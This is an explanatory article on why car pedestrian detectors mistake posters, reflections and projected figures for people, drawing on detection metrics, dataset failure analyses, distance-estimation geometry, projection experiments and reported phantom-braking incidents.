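# Images and reflections of people as false pedestrian detections

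## What are these false detections, and which cases count?

Cars that use cameras to detect pedestrians sometimes report a person where there is only an image of one, such as a printed advertisement, a reflection in a window or a figure projected onto the road. Engineers call this a false positive. It often has no effect, but sometimes the car brakes.

A car is travelling along a city street at 30 km/h. The bus ahead has a film advertisement with two life-size actors across its back. On the right, a shop window reflects a woman waiting on the opposite pavement. Further on, a man stands at a bus stop in front of a poster of another man. The car's camera records six human figures, of which only the woman on the pavement and the man at the bus stop are real people.

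A pedestrian detector, the software that marks people in sensor data, may well mark all six. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), a study of attacks on driver assistance through print advertisements, a detector marks the people in a bus advertisement as pedestrians. *Vulnerable road user detection* (2019), a review of the field, lists reflections, clothes in shop windows and large advertisements showing people as sources of false detections. According to Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad*, a car blog post, the UK government adviser John McDermid described a driverless vehicle that braked hard for the life-size people in a film advertisement on a bus.

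### From sensor to brake

A driver-assistance system processes camera images in several steps before braking, and it can discard a false detection at any of them. The details vary by manufacturer, but the steps come in much the same order.

The detector first takes a camera image and returns boxes, each with a score for how strongly its contents resemble a person. The software then drops every box whose score is too low. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, write the remaining boxes as D(c) = {R : p(R) > c}, where p(R) is the score of box R and c is the confidence threshold. Raising the threshold removes false detections, but also some correct detections of real people.

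A box in an image has no distance, so the system must next estimate a position. It can use radar, a second camera or lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. It can also use the geometry of a single image, but pictures of people can mislead this method. Feifel and colleagues calculate that a person 1.7 metres tall, 22 metres away, fills about 190 pixels of height in the camera behind one widely used dataset. They also give 22 metres as the distance a car needs for emergency braking from 30 km/h on a slippery road. A printed figure half as tall as the person fills the same 190 pixels at 11 metres, and a billboard figure three times as tall fills them at 66 metres. Software that relied on height alone would report a pedestrian at 22 metres in all three cases. *Vulnerable road user detection* points out that pedestrians should stand on the ground. This cue rules out a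 figure high on a wall, but not a life-size poster at pavement level.

Tracking then links the detections from one image to the next, which gives each object a speed and a heading. A reflection may vanish between two frames, while a poster stays in place and its track looks like a stationary person's. An object's predicted path also depends on how the software classifies it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, documented this in its report on the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. If the software classified an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it generally predicted that the object would follow the lane, but it treated an unknown object as static.

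The forecast matters only in relation to the vehicle's own path. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes software that makes this comparison by drawing a corridor in front of the vehicle. The corridor's length depends on the current speed, and its width on the space the vehicle's body will sweep. The software discards lidar points outside the region of interest, groups the rest into objects, and tracks them. It then checks whether they occupy the corridor and how urgent braking has become, and decides whether to brake hard. A poster on a wall beside a straight road should fall outside the corridor, but the back of a bus in the same lane falls inside it, whether or not actors are pictured on it.

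The last step is the decision to brake. A common measure is time to collision, which *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), the United Nations' approval rules for emergency braking, defines as the distance to the target divided by the relative speed. For a stationary figure 22 metres ahead of a car at 30 km/h, that gives about 2.6 seconds. The original version of the regulation requires a braking demand of at least 5 m/s² once the system has detected an imminent collision with a pedestrian, and a warning to the driver no later than the start of braking. According to Mihalascu's *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?*, the decision in real systems also depends on sensor confidence, the type of hazard and what the driver is already doing.

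### With a driver and without one

Automatic emergency braking is a driver-assistance function that brakes when it predicts a collision and the driver has not reacted enough. The driver is therefore the backup for both missed and false detections. The driver should still be looking if the detector misses a pedestrian, and can override the car if it starts to brake for a poster. Under the UN rules, the driver can do this at any time by steering or by pressing the accelerator hard.

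The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) reproduces the usual scale of driving automation. At levels 1 and 2, the driver watches the road and takes over when something goes wrong. At level 3, the system monitors the road, but a person must be ready to step in. At levels 4 and 5, the system does both jobs, so a driverless vehicle has no person to watch the road or step in.

In *EuroCity Persons*, a large collection of annotated street images from 31 European cities, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2019) write that driver assistance can accept a detection rate of about 90% if there are essentially no false alarms. They argue that self-driving vehicles need considerably better performance because there is no driver.

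### The error terms

A false positive is a reported pedestrian where no person is present. A false negative is a real pedestrian whom the detector fails to report. To count them, researchers compare the detector's boxes with boxes that human annotators have drawn, and usually accept a match if the area the two boxes share is more than half of the area they cover together. Braun and colleagues then compute two figures for each confidence threshold c:

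- miss rate(c) = false negatives / (true positives + false negatives)
- false positives per image(c) = false positives / number of images

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images containing 2,000 pedestrians. If a detector misses 100 of these people and reports 300 who do not exist, its miss rate is 5% and it averages 0.3 false positives per image.

Feifel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false positive. Some boxes lie on or near a real pedestrian but have the wrong size or place. Others, which they call "ghost detections", have nothing to do with any pedestrian, and they consider these strongly disruptive. By their rule, a false detection of a poster with no pedestrian nearby is a ghost detection. They describe ghosts as random, but this fits posters badly, since the same poster can produce the same false detection for every car that passes. The rule would count the printed man behind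 the real man at the bus stop as only a location error, the milder kind, if his box overlapped the real man's by a quarter or more.

Suppression means discarding or downgrading a detection that the system judges false, or delaying the response to it. This is dangerous if the detection is real. The Uber vehicle that crashed in Tempe had an explicit form of suppression, which the company called action suppression. When the software found that avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a very abrupt onset of braking, it withheld braking for one second. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms. In the crash, the hazard was a woman pushing a bicycle. Suppression began 1.2 seconds before the impact and ended 0.2 seconds before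 it. The delay was only part of the failure. The software had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and did not correctly predict her path.

Phantom braking is braking by an automated system with no real hazard ahead. The term covers far more than braking for pictures of people, and neither of the following cases is evidence about posters. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) states that the US road safety regulator had 300 reports when it opened the case, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the closure. Topalidou's *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'* (2026) describes a legal complaint by eleven drivers whose cars stopped without warning, and a French Transport Ministry inquiry into possible software or sensor faults.

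Not every false positive leads to phantom braking, and the harm can depend on how long the false object persists as well as how hard the car brakes. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates perception errors by the braking or steering they would require. In one of its test scenes, a false object required only moderate braking, 1.46 m/s², but lasted for 24 frames. It received the highest disruption score because the lost speed added up.

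### The poster and the weakness

A car can brake for a picture or reflection of a person even when its camera works and its software runs as its engineers wrote it. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality", and two of its terms are useful here.

A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a system's technical capability or specification that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a circumstance, called the triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The functional insufficiency is the low accuracy of the system's perception, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the confusion.

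In the poster case, the triggering condition is the poster, seen from a certain distance and in a certain light. The functional insufficiency is the detector's inability to tell a depiction (a picture of a person on a surface) from a real person. If nobody specified what the vehicle should do about pictures of people, the specification also has a gap, which a better detector alone would not close. Until someone has shown that a given poster can set off the reaction, ISO calls it a *potential* triggering condition.

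The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so a figure that an attacker projects onto the road to stop cars may belong under other rules, even if an advertiser's light show causes false detections through the same weakness in the detector.

### Which cases count

The table classifies ten situations by whether a human body is physically present at the reported position. The last column applies to lidar. Its entries for glass and for wet or glossy surfaces describe typical behaviour, which varies with the angle and the sensor.

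| Case | Body present? | Where is the body? | What the camera receives | What the distance sensor receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billboard | No | – | A printed figure, often larger than life and above street level | A flat board at the board's distance |
| Poster at a bus stop | No | – | A printed figure, often near life size, at pavement height | A flat panel, sometimes with a glass cover |
| Bus wrap | No | – | A printed figure that moves with the bus | The nearly flat side or back of a bus, itself a real obstacle |
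| Video screen | No | – | A figure that can walk, turn and wave | A flat screen that stays in place |
| Shop-window reflection | Yes, elsewhere | On the street side of the glass | A mirror image that seems to stand inside the shop | The glass, objects behind it, or stray points from the mirrored scene |
| Polished vehicle | Yes, elsewhere | Near the vehicle, outside its bodywork | A bent or stretched mirror image within the vehicle's outline | The vehicle's surface, with gaps where the paint deflects the pulse |
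| Wet road | Yes, elsewhere | Above the road surface, often right at the edge of the reflection | An upside-down figure on the road | Few points from the road, sometimes stray points below it |
| Projected figure | No | – | A human shape made of light | Bare road or wall |
| Person behind glass | Yes | Where the figure appears, behind the window | A real person, perhaps dim or mixed with reflections | The glass, the body, or both |
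| Person in front of a picture of a person | Yes, one | In front of the picture | Two figures, which may overlap | A body-shaped group of points in front of a flat surface |

The last two columns differ most for flat pictures. Discover Magazine's *Driverless Cars Still Have Blind Spots. How Can Experts Fix Them?* compares a person 100 metres away with a full-size poster at the same distance. Cameras record the same thing in both cases, while lidar can show whether the object is flat. Waymo (2021), the robotaxi company, gives a similar example in which lidar can help to show that a stop sign is a reflection in a storefront or a picture on the back of a bus.

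A person pictured on a bus wrap is a false pedestrian, but the bus is a real obstacle, so a car that brakes because the bus has stopped is behaving correctly. It brakes for a phantom only if it reacts to the pictured people as though they were standing on the road. A reflection in a shop window is a false positive at the place where it appears, but the reflected person is real and may be about to cross. *bAdvertisement* provides indirect evidence about projected figures. It reports that the Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-assistance camera, accepted traffic signs projected onto the leaves of a tree, but a pedestrian function might respond differently.

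Detecting a person behind glass is correct because the person is real, even if the car has no reason to brake for someone sitting in a café, separated from it by a wall and a window. Braun and colleagues tag such people and treat them as ignore regions, areas of a test image where detections count as neither right nor wrong. They put depictions and reflections in a separate class, and if a detector reports one as a pedestrian, they count it as a false positive.

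The table does not include clothes on a shop mannequin. They can also cause a false positive, but they have volume, so a check for flatness would not remove them.

The car could make two errors at the bus stop, where a real man stands within a metre of a man printed on a poster. It may brake unnecessarily for the printed man. Or its software may dismiss both figures as part of the poster, and the car may drive on as the real man steps off the kerb.

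## Why does a detector take a picture for a person, and how often?

The camera records the real man at the bus stop and the printed man behind him in the same way. Each pixel records the colour and brightness of the light arriving along one line of sight, but not how far that light has travelled. A printed jacket that has the same colour as a real one and hangs in the same light therefore produces nearly the same pixel values.

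Up close, a print is usually easy to recognise because the paper shines or the light on the printed face comes from the wrong side. Finer clues, such as print dots and the grain of the paper, disappear with distance. In the camera that Braun and colleagues used for EuroCity Persons, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 100 pixels tall at 25 metres and about 80 pixels tall at 31 metres. At 31 metres, one pixel covers roughly two centimetres, which is far larger than those details.

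A single image often contains enough information to recognise a poster, even when the figure alone does not, because the image also shows the figure's surroundings. The poster may have a frame and lettering, and the printed body may end at the waist or have its feet well above the pavement.

One experiment suggests that detectors have left much of the information in a single image unused. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) asked people to mark pedestrians in street images from Los Angeles, shown in random order and without the frames before and after. The people had a log-average miss rate of 5.6%, compared with 18.5% for the best detector of the time. This rate is averaged over a range from 0.01 to 1 false positive per image. The figures cover errors of every kind, so they do not measure how well people reject posters. A single image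 was also not always enough to decide whether a person was present, so when Zhang and colleagues later corrected the dataset's labels, they let the annotators watch the whole video.

### What training teaches the detector

A modern detector is a neural network trained on street images in which annotators have drawn boxes around the pedestrians. The training software compares the network's output with those boxes and adjusts the network so that scores rise on the people and fall elsewhere. After many rounds, the network responds to the outlines, textures and colours that separate people from cars and trees, nearly all of which also appear in a good photograph of a person.

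One explanation for these false detections is that the detectors' training data lack examples of people labelled as fake. Detectors also only match visual features, but this explains little, because a poster's frame and lettering are visual features too, and a detector that had learned to use them could reject many posters. The design of Faster R-CNN, the detector that Braun and colleagues examined most closely, does not prevent it from learning this. It picks out regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one, using features that can depend on an area larger than the region itself, so the frame around a figure can affect the figure's score.

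The second part is more useful, but it needs a qualification. In ordinary training, everything outside the person boxes serves as background, so a poster in a training image is already an example of something that is not a person, unless an annotator boxed it as a pedestrian or the software left that area out. It just has no label of its own. Such examples may also be too rare to matter, since a network that scores every picture of a person as a person adds little to its training error if the training images contain very few such pictures.

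Three of the experiments by Braun and colleagues bear on this, although none of them isolates posters:

- **Riders as a separate class.** A detector trained only on pedestrians often reports cyclists and other riders as pedestrians. With these reports counted as errors, its log-average miss rate was 11.0%. Training the detector on riders as a second class lowered this to 10.3%. Braun and colleagues suggest doing the same with depictions and reflections, which they had already labelled, but they did not test it.
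- **False labels.** The team added false person boxes to the training data. One randomly placed box for every five real ones made no difference. They then tried boxes around things that a half-trained detector had mistaken for people, about one for every ten real pedestrians. The log-average miss rate rose from 9.4% to 12.7%.
- **Hard examples.** Some training methods concentrate on the regions where the network is most wrong, which should include any poster with a high score. In one detector, R-FCN, this improved the result only from 12.2% to 12.1%.

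The first two results support the idea that labels on lookalikes matter. Boxing posters as pedestrians would probably harm a detector much as the false labels did in the second experiment, and correct labels on posters may help more than their small number suggests. The third result is a reason for caution, though an overall score could hide an improvement on posters.

Context can also mislead. A real person in a doorway has straight edges on both sides, a person outside a shop may stand under lettering, and a parked car can hide anyone's feet. A detector that relied heavily on such clues would reject more posters but might also miss some of these people.

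### The EuroCity Persons failure analysis

The most detailed published analysis of these errors dates from 2019 and uses an even older detector. The analysis is evidence of why the errors happen, but not of how often today's vehicles make them.

Braun and colleagues recorded 53 hours of video from a moving car in 12 countries. From this they took over 47,300 images, in which annotators marked more than 238,200 people. The team trained four types of detector. They then took a version of Faster R-CNN that did well on small and partly hidden pedestrians, set its threshold to give 0.3 false positives per image, and sorted its errors by eye. Clothes, pictures of people and reflections were among the main things it confused with real pedestrians.

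Three years earlier, Zhang and colleagues had sorted 402 false positives from an older type of detector, at a rate of 0.1 per image. Apart from badly placed boxes around real people, the detector mostly mistook vertical structures, tree leaves and traffic lights for pedestrians. It seems plausible that as detectors improve, they first stop mistaking trees for people, and that the remaining errors involve the things that look most like people. The comparison is imperfect because the older images came from Los Angeles and had a much lower resolution, while the European ones probably contain more shop windows.

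Braun and colleagues also counted the types of error at many thresholds, from a very lenient one with 6 false positives per image to a very strict one with 0.004. They separated localisation errors, whose boxes touch a labelled person or an ignore region, from confusions with the background, which include depictions and reflections. Background confusions rose from about 40% of the errors at the lenient end to about 60% at the strict end.

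Within the background group, the share of depictions and reflections grew as the threshold became stricter. So did the share of other large background objects, a category that would include clothes. Braun and colleagues plot these shares as curves and describe only their direction in words, but their text implies that depictions and reflections made up less than about 60% of the false positives at the strictest setting.

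The strict end of those curves is based on few false positives. The daytime test set contains roughly 12,000 images, so 0.004 false positives per image amounts to about 50 boxes. At 0.3 per image there are about 3,600, which is a much firmer basis, but some of those boxes were correct detections. When the team checked the detector's output by hand at this setting, they found 230 people whom the annotators had missed.

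### Why a stricter threshold leaves pictures behind

A share can grow even when the number does not. The table below shows what happens when the threshold is raised twice on the test set from the earlier example, which has 1,000 images and 2,000 pedestrians. The numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Missed pedestrians | Miss rate | False positives | False positives per image | Depictions and reflections among them |
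|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 5% | 300 | 0.3 | 30 (10%) |
| Medium | 200 | 10% | 100 | 0.1 | 25 (25%) |
| High | 500 | 25% | 20 | 0.02 | 8 (40%) |

Between the low and the medium threshold, 25 of the 30 depictions and reflections remain, or 83%. Of the 270 other false positives, only 75 remain, or 28%. The same holds in general. Let P(c) be the number of depictions and reflections that score above a threshold c, and F(c) the number of all false positives above it. If P/F is larger at a strict threshold c₂ than at a lenient threshold c₁, then

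P(c₂) / P(c₁) > F(c₂) / F(c₁).

A larger fraction of the depictions and reflections remains at the stricter threshold, so the pattern in EuroCity Persons implies that these errors tend to have high scores. Raising the threshold is therefore a poor way to remove them. In the table, the first increase removes five of them, but the detector then misses another 100 real people.

A detector's score measures how much something looks like a person, not the probability that a real person is there, so a detector can give a poster a high score without malfunctioning.

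At a rate of 0.3 false positives per image, about three quarters were less than 80 pixels tall, the height at which a real person more than 31 metres away would appear. At city speeds, a car would not yet need to brake for many of these. But Braun and colleagues note that depictions, reflections and clothes also produced high-scoring false positives taller than 80 pixels. These are more serious, because a real person of that size would be close to the car.

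### More recent measurements

There appears to be no published rate from 2024 to 2026 for how often current detectors mistake images or reflections of people for pedestrians. Overall detection scores are available, but they do not measure this.

Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Pedestrian Detection*, list advertisements and reflections among the things that confuse detectors, but attribute most failures to small or partly hidden pedestrians. They tested a detector with several successive classification stages, each meant to reject harder false positives than the one before. On EuroCity Persons it reached a log-average miss rate of 6.6%, against 7.3% for the best Faster R-CNN version, so it missed fewer people on average at the same number of false positives. The miss rate does not show how many of those false positives were posters.

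Hasan and colleagues also found that results from one dataset may not hold on another. CSP, a detector designed for pedestrians, had a log-average miss rate of 5.0% on the Los Angeles images when trained on images from the same source, and 12.1% when trained on images from Germany and neighbouring countries. The miss rate of their own detector rose less, from 6.2% to 8.8%. The rate at which detectors mistake posters for people might vary even more between places, since the amount of street advertising also varies.

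*Visual tracking of vulnerable road users for automated driving* (Krebs, 2026) introduces EuroCity Persons 2.0, a much larger successor to the 2019 dataset, with more than 2 million images and over 220,000 tracked people from 29 cities. Krebs built it mainly for tracking people from frame to frame, and the summary of results covers tracking accuracy and label quality but gives no rate for depictions or reflections. Feifel and colleagues' ghost detections do not provide one either, because that category includes many errors besides posters.

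The same gap exists for two newer kinds of system. Multi-camera 3D detectors combine several views to estimate where an object stands and how large it is. Vision-language models connect images with text, and were probably trained on many captions that mention posters and billboards. Such a model may well identify a poster correctly when someone asks about it, but that does not establish its error rate on thousands of small figures in street scenes. Manufacturers may have measured error rates for their own systems. Without those measurements, it would be wrong to assume that the weakness seen in 2019 is still as severe, or that larger models have removed it.

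### From errors per image to errors per kilometre

Even with an up-to-date rate per image, a passenger could not work out how many false pedestrians to expect on a journey. Braun and colleagues recorded 20 frames per second but kept only one in 80, or one every four seconds. A car at 30 km/h covers 33 metres in that time, so a poster it passes may appear in only one image, or in none. If the car waits at a red light for 40 seconds, the same poster can appear in ten.

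To convert one rate into the other, one has to know how long each false detection lasts. Let q be the false positives per image, r the frames per second, v the speed in km/h, and n the average number of frames in which the detector reports the same false object. Then

false objects per kilometre = 3,600 × r × q / (v × n).

At 20 frames per second and 0.3 false positives per image, a detector in a car travelling at 30 km/h produces 720 false boxes per kilometre. These could come from 720 different objects, or from only 12 if each object were falsely detected for 60 frames, or three seconds. The rate per image is the same in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from isolated images which count is closer to the truth.

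False detections of posters probably last longer than most others. Many false positives arise when objects at different distances happen to line up into a human shape, which breaks up as the car moves. Braun and colleagues say that tracking can suppress these chance shapes, and cite earlier work in which it removed up to 37% of false positives. Tracking doesn't remove a printed figure, because the figure keeps its shape.

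Continuous recordings could provide the missing number. EuroCity Persons 2.0 tracks people over time, and the method Krebs used to label it also uses measurements of the car's movement. A researcher could run a detector on the recordings, count each persistent false object once and divide by the distance driven. The labels would need checking first, because software generated most of them from camera detections, guided by hand-labelled frames, and might have labelled a repeatedly detected poster as a person. The count would also include false pedestrians outside the car's path.

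## When does a picture of a person make a car brake?

A car that mistakes a poster for a pedestrian should not brake unless its software also predicts a collision. With most posters it doesn't, because either the picture is outside the car's predicted path or the software estimates that it is too far away for a collision to be imminent.

### Which pictures lie in the path?

Suppose the car is 1.8 metres wide and the poster at the bus stop is 3 metres to the right of the car's centre line. On a straight road, the car will pass about two metres from the printed man. The image also never moves towards the road, so tracking gives the software no reason to predict that the man will cross.

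But the software cannot ignore everything beside the lane, because real people step off kerbs. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft rule for emergency braking, *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), reflects this in its statement of purpose, which limits the car-to-car task to rear-end collisions within the lane but sets no such limit for pedestrians. To brake in time for someone who steps out, a developer has to widen the corridor or predict where people at the kerb will go. Either change makes the software more likely to treat a poster near the kerb as a hazard.

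Some systems also detect pedestrians only when the whole body is visible. According to Volvo Cars' *Collision warning*, a manual page for an older model, the pedestrian function has to identify a head, arms, shoulders and legs. It also has to identify how a person moves when walking or running, although it can detect someone standing still. It should therefore not detect an actor shown only from the waist up in an advertisement, but it might detect a full-length figure.

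Pictures on a vehicle ahead in the same lane are always in the car's path. This should not matter while the car follows a bus at a steady distance, because the printed people move forward as fast as the car does. It would matter if the software treated anything it classifies as a pedestrian as moving at walking pace. When the car pulls out to pass a stopped bus, the bus is no longer in the way, but a person at its rear corner could step out in front of the car. A life-size figure printed near that corner is where such a person would stand.

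A hoarding on the outside of a bend can also appear to be in a car's path. If the software predicts the path from the current steering angle, the corridor stays straight until the car begins to turn. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car that kept going straight would be about 5 metres outside the curve after 22 metres. A car entering the bend at 30 km/h therefore appears to be 2.6 seconds from hitting a person pictured on a hoarding at that point. The software stops predicting a collision once the car turns, or earlier if it uses a map or the lane markings to predict the bend. The same can happen at junctions, where a turning car's corridor sweeps across the corner. The 2021 manual for Kia's K5 saloon lists driving past pedestrians, signs or structures near an intersection among the situations that can affect its collision avoidance.

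*Seeing is Deceiving (2025)*, a study of attacks on lidar, shows how a self-driving vehicle with a safety driver on board responds to false obstacles in a turn. The obstacles came from mirrors, so the results are not evidence about pictures. The vehicle stopped for the false obstacle in every successful trial. In one arrangement, the obstacle appeared at very close range, when the vehicle had almost passed the middle of the turn. In another, it appeared earlier, and the vehicle slowed briefly before stopping. In a third, the vehicle made a full emergency stop for an object that its software had labelled only as "unknown". A false obstacle in the path can therefore stop a vehicle even if the software does not identify it as a person.

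A figure on the road surface is also in the car's path if it lies in the car's lane. Everything on a flat road appears below the horizon, which is level with the camera. If the camera is 1.4 metres above the road, the figure can therefore never look as tall as a standing adult, though it can still look like a child.

### How far away does the figure seem?

Pictures can mislead software that estimates distance from a single image, as the earlier billboard examples showed. Whether the software overestimates or underestimates the distance depends on the method it uses.

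One method assumes that every pedestrian is 1.7 metres tall. Let H be the figure's real height, Z its real distance and f the camera's focal length in pixels. The figure's height in the image is h = f × H / Z. The software knows h and f but not H, so it uses 1.7 metres instead:

distance from height = f × 1.7 / h = Z × 1.7 / H.

The software therefore detects a printed figure 3.4 metres tall and 60 metres away as a person 30 metres away. At 50 km/h, the car would reach that apparent person in 2.2 seconds, but it would take 4.3 seconds to reach the billboard. The software keeps the figure on the same line of sight, so halving the distance also halves the sideways offset. If the printed figure is 4 metres to the right of the car's centre line, the software places the person 2 metres to the right, much closer to the car's path.

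The other method looks at where the feet meet the road. Let c be the camera's height and b the height of the printed feet above a flat road. The line of sight from the camera to the feet drops by c − b over the distance Z. The software assumes that the feet are on the ground, so it follows the line further down until it has dropped by the full height c:

distance from feet = Z × c / (c − b).

With the camera 1.4 metres above the road, a figure on a poster 20 metres away seems to be 20 × 1.4 / 0.4 = 70 metres away if its feet are 1.0 metre above the road. If the figure is really 3 metres to the right, the software places it 10.5 metres to the right, well outside the car's path. The estimated distance shrinks as the car approaches, but it remains 3.5 times the true distance. If the software brakes when a collision seems 1.5 seconds away, then at 30 km/h it brakes at an estimated distance of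 12.5 metres, when the poster is really only 3.6 metres from the car. If the feet are as high as the camera or higher, the line from the camera through the feet never reaches the road, and this method gives no distance.

Both methods give roughly the same distance for a standing adult on a flat road. A large disagreement therefore suggests that something about the figure is unusual, but it does not prove that the figure is a picture, as the following examples show. These examples assume that the software measures only the part of the figure visible to the camera.

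| Figure | Real distance | Distance from height | Distance from feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, 3.4 m tall, feet at road level | 60 m | 30 m | 60 m |
| Printed, 1.7 m tall, feet 1.0 m above the road | 20 m | 20 m | 70 m |
| Printed, 1.28 m tall, feet 0.35 m above the road | 15 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| Real child, 1.1 m tall | 20 m | 31 m | 20 m |
| Real adult, 1.7 m tall, hidden below 0.8 m by a parked car | 20 m | 38 m | 47 m |

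The small printed figure passes the comparison because both methods happen to misjudge its distance by the same amount. A life-size figure at pavement level would also pass, since both methods would get its distance right. The real child and the adult behind the parked car both fail. A developer could have the software consult another sensor when the methods disagree, but software that discarded every such detection would miss some of the people who most need the car to brake. Slopes add to the problem, because software that assumes a flat road also places a real person on a rising road too far away.

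Some manufacturers specify the range of pedestrian heights their systems can detect. An Acura manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *Collision Mitigation Braking System* warns that the system may not detect pedestrians shorter than about 1 metre or taller than about 2 metres. A limit like this could exclude giant billboard figures, but only if the system finds distance without assuming the figure's height, because the method that assumes a height treats every figure as 1.7 metres tall.

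Wrong distances also produce wrong speeds. As a car approaches the 3.4-metre figure at 50 km/h, the distance estimated from the figure's height shrinks at only 25 km/h, as though the person were running away at 25 km/h. As a car approaches the raised figure at 30 km/h, the distance estimated from the figure's feet shrinks at 105 km/h, as though the person were running towards the car at 75 km/h. No pedestrian can run that fast, so software that checks for plausible speeds could catch this error after a few frames.

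The estimated time to collision can still be right. If the software divides its estimated distance by the speed at which that estimate shrinks, both numbers are wrong by the same factor, which cancels out. The sideways position remains wrong, so the software may correctly estimate when the car will reach the billboard but place the billboard too close to the car's path.

### The projection and screen experiments

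The best-known experiments on braking for images are in *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020), where ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems. The team projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X towards it with the cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car had Tesla's hardware version 2.5, which included a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors. The car displayed the projection as a person and braked to 14 mph (23 km/h).

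This is direct evidence that a flat image of a person can make a production car brake, even one that carries a distance sensor. But the Tesla must have braked either briefly or gently, since a car braking at the 5 m/s² that the UN regulation requires for emergency braking loses 4 mph in less than 0.4 seconds. The team attributed the braking to Autopilot, Tesla's combined steering and speed assistance, so the result may not apply to automatic emergency braking, which can intervene under different conditions. The test was a demonstration with one type of car at one speed, and it does not show how often such a car would brake for a projection, let alone a roadside poster.

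Paganini's *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), a security blog post with the same title as the paper, reproduces the team's explanation for why the car braked although the radar should have detected nothing there. They believed the cause was probably a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car treats a visual projection as real even if no other sensor detects it. This is a conjecture about software that the team could test only from outside. The team kept Tesla and Mobileye informed of its findings between May and October 2019, but the post includes no reply from either company.

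Another possible explanation is that the software relied on the camera because the radar provided no useful information. An expert quoted by Wu (2024), in *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China's Li Auto Says*, describes automotive radar as less sensitive to static objects. If it often fails to detect people who are standing still, a missing radar signal is weak evidence that nobody is there. Both explanations fit the result, and they can both be true, since a weak radar is a good reason for a cautious policy.

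According to Paganini, the Tesla also took a projected car for a real one, and projected lane markings made its Autopilot cross into the lane of oncoming traffic. In one of the experiments with road signs, the team showed a Tesla Model X projected stop signs for between 41 milliseconds and one second. The car detected every sign shown for more than 416 milliseconds. A car at 30 km/h travels about 3.5 metres in that time, and a printed figure usually stays in view for much longer, so requiring a short minimum viewing time would not protect a car against posters. But the experiment measured how quickly the car recognised signs, and the pedestrian function may need more or less time.

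*Demo*, a short 2021 paper by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, describes a test in which a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road stood in for a digital billboard. The television showed an advertisement in which a stop sign appeared for half a second. A Tesla running on Autopilot detected the sign and stopped.

That result does not carry over easily to pictures of people. Stop signs beside the road apply to cars, so a car can stop for a false one without predicting a collision. A false pedestrian has to be in the car's path, or about to enter it, to make the car brake. The television in the test was in the path, but few billboards are.

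In its final test, *bAdvertisement* placed a printed lottery advertisement containing a speed-limit sign on the back of a car, in view of a Mobileye 630 PRO. The image was again of a sign rather than a person, and in the 2020 experiments the same device responded to false signs by notifying the driver.

Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) first released their projection result in January of that year, almost seven years ago. Manufacturers have since changed both their sensors and software. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test with pictures of people on a 2025 or 2026 vehicle, so it is unclear whether current cars would still brake.

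### Braking events on public roads

Reports from public roads cover a wider range of vehicles than the experiments but usually provide weaker evidence. The table grades four events by who identified the picture as the cause.

| Event | Picture | Reported reaction | Evidence that the picture was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla on Autopilot, Australia, 2020 | Radio presenter on a bus | Stopped repeatedly | Driver's report |
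| Li Auto L7, China, May 2023 | Sprinter on a billboard | Emergency braking | Press reports that name no source |
| Li Auto L9 Pro, China, 2024 | Small truck on a billboard | Sudden braking, then a rear-end collision | Owner's report, confirmed by a company statement |
| Unnamed driverless vehicle, date unknown | Film actors on a bus | Emergency stop | Second-hand account by an expert |

No official finding attributes the braking in any of these events to a picture. The L9 Pro case is the best documented, although it involved a picture of a vehicle rather than a person. The car was on an expressway in Hubei province with its driver assistance switched on when it braked suddenly, and the driver behind could not avoid hitting it. The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car* puts the speed at just under 50 mph (80 km/h), based on a video. The Chinese newspaper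 海峡都市报 reported in *误把广告牌当真车 高速紧急刹车致后车追尾* (2024) that two airbags deployed and the owner had minor injuries to the hand and face.

Wu reports that Li Auto, the manufacturer, investigated and concluded that the system had mistaken the pictured truck for a real one parked ahead. This is fairly strong evidence because the admission went against the company's own interest. The traffic police made an official finding only on liability, holding the owner of the L9 Pro fully responsible for the collision.

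The accounts disagree about the sensors and the position of the billboard. The Autopian lists lidar among the sensors that failed to prevent the error, but also notes that cheaper versions of the L9 do not have it. Li Auto's customer service told 海峡都市报 that the L9 Pro recognises obstacles with cameras and radar. The case is therefore not evidence that lidar failed to detect that a picture was flat. Wu describes a roadside billboard, while The Autopian says the car passed under it. If it did hang over the road, any software that ignored its height would have placed it in the car's path.

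An engineer who develops automated driving software told 海峡都市报 that such errors are quite common in driver assistance, and that some can be ruled out because the object's apparent point of contact with the ground is too high. Estimating distance from a person's feet relies on the same clue. A truck pictured high above the road would have its wheels above the camera's horizon, which is impossible for a real vehicle on a flat road. Either the L9 Pro did not make this check or other evidence outweighed it, and it is unclear which from Li Auto's reported statements. The engineer also expected a system with several cameras to solve the problem, because it can measure how high an object is above the ground.

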